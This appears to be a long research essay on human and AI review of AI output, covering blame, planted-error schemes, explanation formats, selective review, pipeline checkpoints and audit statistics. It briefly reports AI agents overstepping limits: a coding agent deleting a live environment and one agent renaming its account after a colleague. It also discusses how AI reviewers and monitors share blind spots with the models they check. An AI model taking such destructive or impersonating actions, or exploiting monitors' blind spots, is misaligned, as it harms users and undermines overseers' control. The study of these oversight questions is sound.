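The last person to touch a decision is easy to identify and blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Elish (2019) describes how people can hold a human operator responsible for an automated system the operator had little control over. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. In Elish's account, the operator protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it by taking the blame.

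One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open and let coolant escape, but a light on the control panel suggested that the valve had closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close the valve. Early accounts stressed the mistakes of the operators, whom the panel had misled.

In 25 of 58 failed runs by one system, the model provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent, and the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The people who labelled these 25 runs blamed the coordinating agent in four and another agent, usually the one that browsed the web, in 21. Those labels are not necessarily wrong, because an agent may have made a mistake before the crash. But the labellers could only blame an agent, so they could not record a fault in the surrounding software.

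Companies can also benefit from blaming a failure on human error. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon's coding agent Kiro had caused a 13-hour interruption to one of the company's cloud services by deleting and recreating the environment it was working in. Amazon blamed user error, saying that an engineer's access permissions were too broad and that the same thing could have happened with any tool. Both accounts can be true. Amazon later required a second person to review access to live systems, which suggests that it saw a weakness in its own procedures as well as in one engineer's permissions.

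There is still a good case for holding reviewers responsible. A reviewer's signature states that someone has checked the work, and patients, customers and courts rely on it. If reviewers never answer for false statements, those people learn nothing from a signature. Responsibility also affects reviewers' effort. In Yin and colleagues' model, rewards alone become very expensive when errors are rare, and penalties for missed errors avoid that cost.

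The death of Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018 shows why neither view is enough alone. An Uber test car was driving itself when it hit her as she crossed the road with a bicycle. Its sensors had detected something 5.6 seconds earlier, but the software did not recognize in time that a person was in the car's path. The safety operator had been looking at a phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It also faulted Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about the complacency that automation brings. Uber had earlier cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

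Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Holding the operator responsible was fair, since the job was to watch the road and doing so was possible. But charging only the operator is harder to defend as a way to prevent another death, because Uber had chosen a task that Bainbridge would have expected people to do badly, and it could change that task for every car at once.

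Blame should depend on what the person could see and do. A reviewer with the time, information and authority to refuse is responsible for an error they could reasonably have caught. The doctors at Cigna could not have judged a claim in 1.2 seconds, but they knew that and signed anyway, so they are responsible for signing, not for missing what was in the records. The managers who designed the process bear more responsibility because they set the pace and could have changed it. Punishing only the doctors would not give later reviewers more time.

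## Trials of ways to strengthen or replace review

A company that wants to let fewer errors through can help its reviewers catch a larger share, send them fewer items, add checkers that make different mistakes, or show that the AI is good enough to go unchecked. Researchers have tried all of these, mostly in simulations and short experiments. Few tests compare the remedy with spending the same money on a better AI.

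### Planted errors

Planting known errors among real work can raise the catch rate s if reviewers have a reason to look for them. Yin and colleagues propose a scheme in which the employer picks a small share of items at random, called sentinel tasks, shows the reviewer a wrong AI answer for each, and pays a bonus if the reviewer corrects it. A reviewer who accepts everything from a good AI passes nearly all ordinary spot checks but never earns this bonus.

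Suppose again that catching a share s of the errors takes the reviewer effort worth s²/2. If a share g of the items are sentinels and each one caught earns a bonus of b, checking adds gbs to expected pay, so the reviewer's best catch rate is gb. With sentinels in 5% of items and a bonus of 16, the reviewer, who cannot tell planted errors from real ones, catches 80% of both. The bonuses cost 0.05 × 0.8 × 16 = 0.64 per item, however rarely the AI is wrong. Paying for correct results instead cost about 80 per item for the same catch rate at an AI error rate of 1%. The employer also has to prepare the sentinels and remove any that the reviewer misses.

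Yin and colleagues tested the scheme only on simulated workers who respond to bonuses as the model assumes. The scheme cut the cost of reaching a given statistical precision by roughly 70% to 80% when combined with a method for choosing which items to send to people. Real workers may respond less predictably, although data-labelling companies have long used questions with known answers to screen workers and set bonuses.

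Airports have tested baggage screeners with planted threats for decades. Threat image projection software adds a stored picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag, then displays a message that it was a test. Managers can use the results to calculate each screener's catch rate, but this does not guarantee that checkpoints are safe. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover testers had got mock weapons or explosives past US airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, although the US was using the software. Some of the testers hid items on their bodies, and the software only gives screeners practice in finding items in bags.

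Concentrating the planted targets may work better than spreading them out. In laboratory searches, Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that short bursts of practice with many targets and full feedback helped people keep a suitable threshold when targets became rare again. In the breast-screening experiment by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, radiologists missed 30% of the cancers the researchers had spread over nine months of ordinary work. Planting occasional targets without feedback or reward can show what share of them reviewers catch, but may do little to increase it.

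Reviewers may also learn to recognise the sentinels. If they can do so with certainty, they will check only those, and the measured catch rate will be high while real errors get through. Partial recognition does less damage. If reviewers in the example think an ordinary item is only 80% as likely to be a sentinel as it would be under random selection, their catch rate on real errors falls from 80% to 64%. Sentinels based on the AI's own past mistakes are harder to recognise than those based on invented mistakes, but somebody has already caught those past mistakes, so they leave out the kinds that reviewers always miss.

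More checking can also take more time than it saves. In the example from *Counting the Bandages*, the AI is wrong 1% of the time. Putting sentinels in 5% of drafts would lead a reviewer to spend about nine more minutes checking each draft, but would prevent only about four minutes' worth of damage. Sentinels make more sense when missed errors do much more harm than in that example, or when reviewers trust the AI too much.

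### Work that is easier to check

In Lijo's model, halving the time it takes to find an error halves the escape rate whenever checking is worthwhile, but it does not always save reviewers time. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, the best checking time falls from 12.3 minutes to 7.9. If it is wrong 1% of the time, the best checking time rises from 0.8 minutes to 2.1, because more checking is now worth doing.

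Errors that leave a visible trace are easier to find. Lijo limited an AI reviewer to between one and nine lookups per draft. The reviewer caught 89% of the errors in which one company's figure replaced another's, which left the same number in the draft twice, but only 44% to 67% of the other kinds. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends creating such traces deliberately. It advises teams to list the claims a reviewer must confirm before approving a change, and to attach to each one a test, a replay or a log that could prove it false. Under this advice, an explanation counts as evidence only if it makes such a check possible. Nobody has tested the advice in a trial, but it addresses the most common failure in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, where programmers checked the agent's code without testing for the fault it contained.

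The format of an explanation can matter a great deal. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases from images and short descriptions. One group worked without AI, and the others saw advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats:

| Format of the advice | Accuracy of the AI alone | Radiologists' gain over the group without AI | Followed the AI when it was wrong | Followed the AI when it was right |
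|---|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% | 81–90% |
| Five possible diagnoses with short reasons | 65% (first choice) | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% | 75–88% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% | 91–94% |

The ranges cover cases where the AI's explanation was right and cases where it was wrong.

Radiologists followed wrong advice about as often when they saw the AI's step-by-step reasoning as when they saw only a diagnosis. They accepted correct advice somewhat more often with the reasoning, and the AI was right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step. The reasoning still showed a benefit in a regression that adjusted for the AI's accuracy, but it made no significant difference in the cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong. Each group saw only four to seven wrong diagnoses,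 which is a small number for measuring how often radiologists catch errors.

The most worrying result came from the list of five diagnoses, which resembles the way doctors normally work. When the AI's first choice was wrong, radiologists who saw the list still followed that choice most of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of named options makes people less likely to think of others. In this experiment, every group of radiologists, even the one given the best explanation, was less accurate than the AI alone.

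### Judgement before advice

Asking reviewers to record their own view before they see the AI's should make their mistakes less dependent on it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* argues that a person who has already read the AI's verdict is no longer an independent check on the AI.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato and colleagues, 2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists working with AI. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested several ways to make people think before relying on AI, including having them decide first, in an online experiment with 199 people. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but people liked them less.

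Committing to a view can also make good advice less useful. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic software whose suggestions improved doctors' accuracy when given before the doctors had formed a hypothesis, but hardly helped when given afterwards.

The best order therefore depends on how good the AI is and what happens after a disagreement. Suppose the AI is wrong 1% of the time, a reviewer working alone is wrong 10% of the time, their mistakes are independent, and they never give the same wrong answer. They will disagree in about 11% of cases, and the AI will be right in about ten of every eleven disagreements. If the reviewer always insisted on their own answer, the error rate would rise from 1% to 10%, but a reviewer who looked again after each disagreement could catch most of the AI's errors.

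Forming a view before seeing the AI's output can take as long as doing the work without AI, so companies might require it only for a sample of items or for dangerous ones. A code reviewer could save time by writing down, before reading a change, which tests it should pass.

### Sending people only the doubtful cases

Selective review reduces the number of items people read, so they can spend more time on each one. It works only if most of the errors are in the items they see. *READY or Not* tests a rule under which an AI states its confidence in each answer, and a clinician reviews every answer with confidence below a threshold.

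Sonnet 5 needed about a quarter less human review than GPT-5.4 to reach the target of 76% correct, because its stated confidence was a better guide to which of its answers were wrong. Across 16 AI systems, accuracy was almost unrelated to the usefulness of stated confidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five confidence levels and could meet the target only if people reviewed everything.

The results also suggest that when people review only some cases, most of the remaining failures can be in the cases nobody reviewed. After selective review, about 14.4% of Sonnet 5's cases still had a wrong answer. In about 11.4% of cases, nobody had reviewed the wrong answer, and reviewers' mistakes accounted for the other 3%. Perfect reviewers would therefore have removed only about a fifth of the failures, while a better way of choosing cases could have removed more.

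That split depends on the assumption that people would resolve 90% of the cases they received. Nobody measured this rate, and people may do worse on the cases that an AI finds most doubtful. The assumption also limits what any system can achieve. For a target of 85%, the method aims for 90% to allow for chance, so every system needed people to review more than 90% of the cases.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* simulates a different way to choose which cases to check before the US food-assistance programme pays out. Reviewers first check specific problems that an AI has flagged, then search unflagged cases that a statistical model rates as risky. This brought 26 of 27 jurisdictions below the error rate at which they would face penalties. Searching by risk score alone brought 25 below it, at about seven times the review cost in the median jurisdiction.

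Much of the saving follows from assumptions about how quickly people can check a flag. If checking a flag takes five minutes, 80% of flags are right, and reviewers correct 80% of the errors those flags identify, each corrected error takes 7.8 minutes. An ordinary check of one part of a case takes ten minutes and corrects an error, if there is one, half the time. If one part in ten contained an error, reviewers would spend 200 minutes per corrected part.

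A case that the AI flags gets no ordinary review. If the AI flags a household's wages, the reviewer checks only the wages, even if the household also has undeclared income. The AI cannot detect that income from the documents, so even a false flag can remove the only check that might have found it. This is one reason the District of Columbia missed the target in the simulation, removing 55% of its payment errors by value when it needed to remove about 57%.

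Dropping the ordinary review may still be the best use of limited time. In the simulation, keeping ordinary checks for the unflagged parts of flagged cases usually left more errors for the same amount of work. An agency could measure how many errors are missed without the ordinary review by fully reviewing a random sample of flagged cases.

### Checkpoints in a research pipeline

A checkpoint in the middle of a pipeline can reduce the errors that reach later steps. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* describes a 280-run experiment in which people had to approve an AI system's research question, its method for establishing cause and effect, and finally publication. They made the first two decisions before seeing the main results, so attractive findings could not influence those choices.

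In the main comparison of 200 runs, 72% failed without the checkpoints and 16% with them. The runs with checkpoints also used fixed code for the data and statistics, so the drop was not due to people alone. In the other 80 runs, described earlier, the checkpoints prevented failures both with and without the fixed code. In the main comparison, failures fell most on population registers from Qing-dynasty China, from 88% to 16%. The researchers expected people to help most with data that the AI had seldom seen in training, but four datasets are too few to confirm this.

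A project that a person stopped because of a serious flaw counted as a success. This makes sense for safety, because review exists to stop bad work, but it means the failure rate does not measure how much good research the pipeline produced. With the checkpoints, 35% of runs still lacked a credible method for establishing cause and effect, so at least 19% of all runs lacked one without counting as failures.

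Under this scoring, a person could get a failure rate of zero by finding some serious fault in every project and stopping it. A full comparison would also report how many sound projects people stopped and how long they spent. The three expert judges were not told which pipeline had produced each record, but a record that ended with a person's refusal could have come from only one pipeline.

One stopped project shows how checkpoints can depend on other checks. The AI was trying to estimate how a Chinese rural health-insurance scheme affected inflammation. A fixed statistical test showed that the groups had been diverging before the scheme began, which undermined the comparison. The AI's early drafts understated this problem, and a person refused publication at the last checkpoint. Without the test, that person might have had much less reason to refuse.

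### AI reviewers and shared mistakes

AI reviewers are cheap to add, but their value depends on whether they overlook the errors that the author model makes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes measuring this by dividing the reviewer's miss rate on the author model's errors by its miss rate on comparable errors from other sources. Suppose an AI reviewer misses 20% of the errors that people plant in code and 50% of those that the author model makes. The ratio is 2.5, so a company that used planted errors to estimate the reviewer's miss rate would see 2.5 times as many of the model's errors get past review as it expected.

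Existing research suggests the ratio is often above one. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Goel and colleagues found that AI models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, and two studies from 2026 found that separate coding agents often fail on the same problems. Another study found security flaws in at least 62% of about 331,000 programs written by nine models, and the models made broadly the same errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* treats shared failure across writing, defending and testing code as a hypothesis, because nobody has measured it across all three.

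Better models could therefore make fewer errors but be worse at catching each other's. Using a reviewer model from another company may not help much, because competing companies train their models on much of the same public code. Fixed analysis tools and mathematical proofs avoid these weaknesses, but only for the kinds of error they cover. None of these checks can detect that the user requested the wrong thing.

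In a 2025 competition run by DARPA, a US defence research agency, AI systems working without human help found 54 of the 63 security flaws that the organisers had planted. Since people introduced these flaws, the high catch rate does not show how often a system would find flaws in code it had written itself.

An extra AI reviewer can also be a waste of money. In one of Lijo's tests, a stronger Claude model reviewed briefs written by a cheaper one. No errors got through, but none did when the stronger model wrote the briefs alone either. Using both models cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long.

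### Making one agent responsible

When several agents divide up a task, they can end up with none of them checking the whole. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked Claude models to build a program that decides which patients to treat for sepsis. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. The data made it impossible to do both, so the agents had to compromise.

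Single agents built programs that caught more sepsis cases than those built by teams of one manager and eight programmers using the same model. The gap was about 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, about 35 for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and five or less for two other models. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it missed patients, or try to fix it. These three behaviours accounted statistically for 84% of the gap. But the Claude model that identified the behaviours from the records knew how each run had ended, which may have influenced its judgement.

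Srinivasan and colleagues tried several ways of adding review, but none reliably closed the gap. They gave each programmer a reviewer, had programmers review one another, and had the manager review everything. They also tried versions in which the reviewers had to consider the safety of the whole system.

Naming one programmer as safety lead worked much better. The lead was responsible for the safety of the finished program and could change any part of it. Having a lead raised the share of sepsis cases caught by 26 percentage points on average. Adding a safety specification written by the manager increased the gain to 32 points. The specification alone added 15 points. It did not lead agents to test the program more often, so it apparently helped by making them more cautious.

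A second task was to build a news recommender that avoids misinformation. Using the lead and the specification together was again the most reliable remedy, but with Opus 4.6 the team still scored eight points below a single agent. The behaviours that explained the gap in the sepsis task explained it less well here.

The safer programs caught more sepsis cases but treated more patients and cost more, so they were not necessarily better. No people took part, and every agent was a Claude model. Still, the result suggests a remedy for harm from interactions between separately approved changes, such as the double charges described earlier. A company could make one engineer responsible for how the changes work together and let that engineer alter any of them.

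### Evidence for dropping the human check

A company that wants to stop checking needs to know that the AI's error rate is below the level at which checking pays. Suppose an auditor examines k randomly chosen drafts and finds no errors. If the true error rate were u, this would happen with probability (1 − u)^k. To rule out an error rate of u or more with 95% confidence, the company needs enough clean audits to bring that probability down to 5%:

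k = ln 20 / (−ln(1 − u)), or about 3/u.

In Lijo's main example, checking stops paying at an error rate of about 0.85%, so the company needs 352 clean audits.

The number of clean audits needed rises with the damage a missed error would do. If that damage were worth 10,000 hours instead of ten, checking would be worthwhile until the AI was wrong less than about once in 120,000 drafts, and the company would need about 360,000 clean audits before it could stop checking. This method can therefore justify dropping review of routine work, but it is impractical for the most dangerous work.

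A good AI can also fail the test by chance. If its error rate is half the 0.85% threshold, it has only about a 22% chance of getting through 352 audits without an error. If the audits find one error, the company needs about 560 audits in total.

In Lijo's experiment with company accounts, checking was worthwhile only if the error rate was above 4.5%. Ruling out a rate that high takes 67 audits that find no errors. The cheaper model wrote 140 briefs without an error, so the company could have skipped review at those stakes. But the briefs covered only 20 sets of accounts, so they are somewhat weaker evidence than 140 unrelated briefs would be.

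A company that relies on clean audits must still know how well its auditor catches errors. If the auditor misses one error in five, the company needs 440 clean audits instead of 352. The result applies only to the kind of work in the sample and the version of the AI that produced it. *READY or Not* requires a new evaluation after any material change to the agent or its tools. Clean audits also put an upper limit only on the error rate, and don't show how bad the next error might be.

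The work and the users can also change after the company stops checking, so it should keep auditing a sample. Suppose it audits one draft in 20 and the AI's error rate jumps to 5%. On average, the AI will produce 400 drafts before an audit finds an error, and by then about 19 other drafts with errors will have gone out. This assumes that auditors catch every error in the drafts they check, which is less likely if they have lost practice.

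Dropping review is less risky if errors can be undone later, but many are hard to undo. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Claude judged that restoring an agent's earlier state would have been enough in 35 of 95 failed runs, and that in 56 the agent would have followed the same faulty plan or policy again. The paper describes an agent in a simulated company that needed information from a colleague. It renamed its own account after the colleague, sent the question to someone else and waited for a reply until the run ended. Restoring the agent's memory would not have changed the account's name back.
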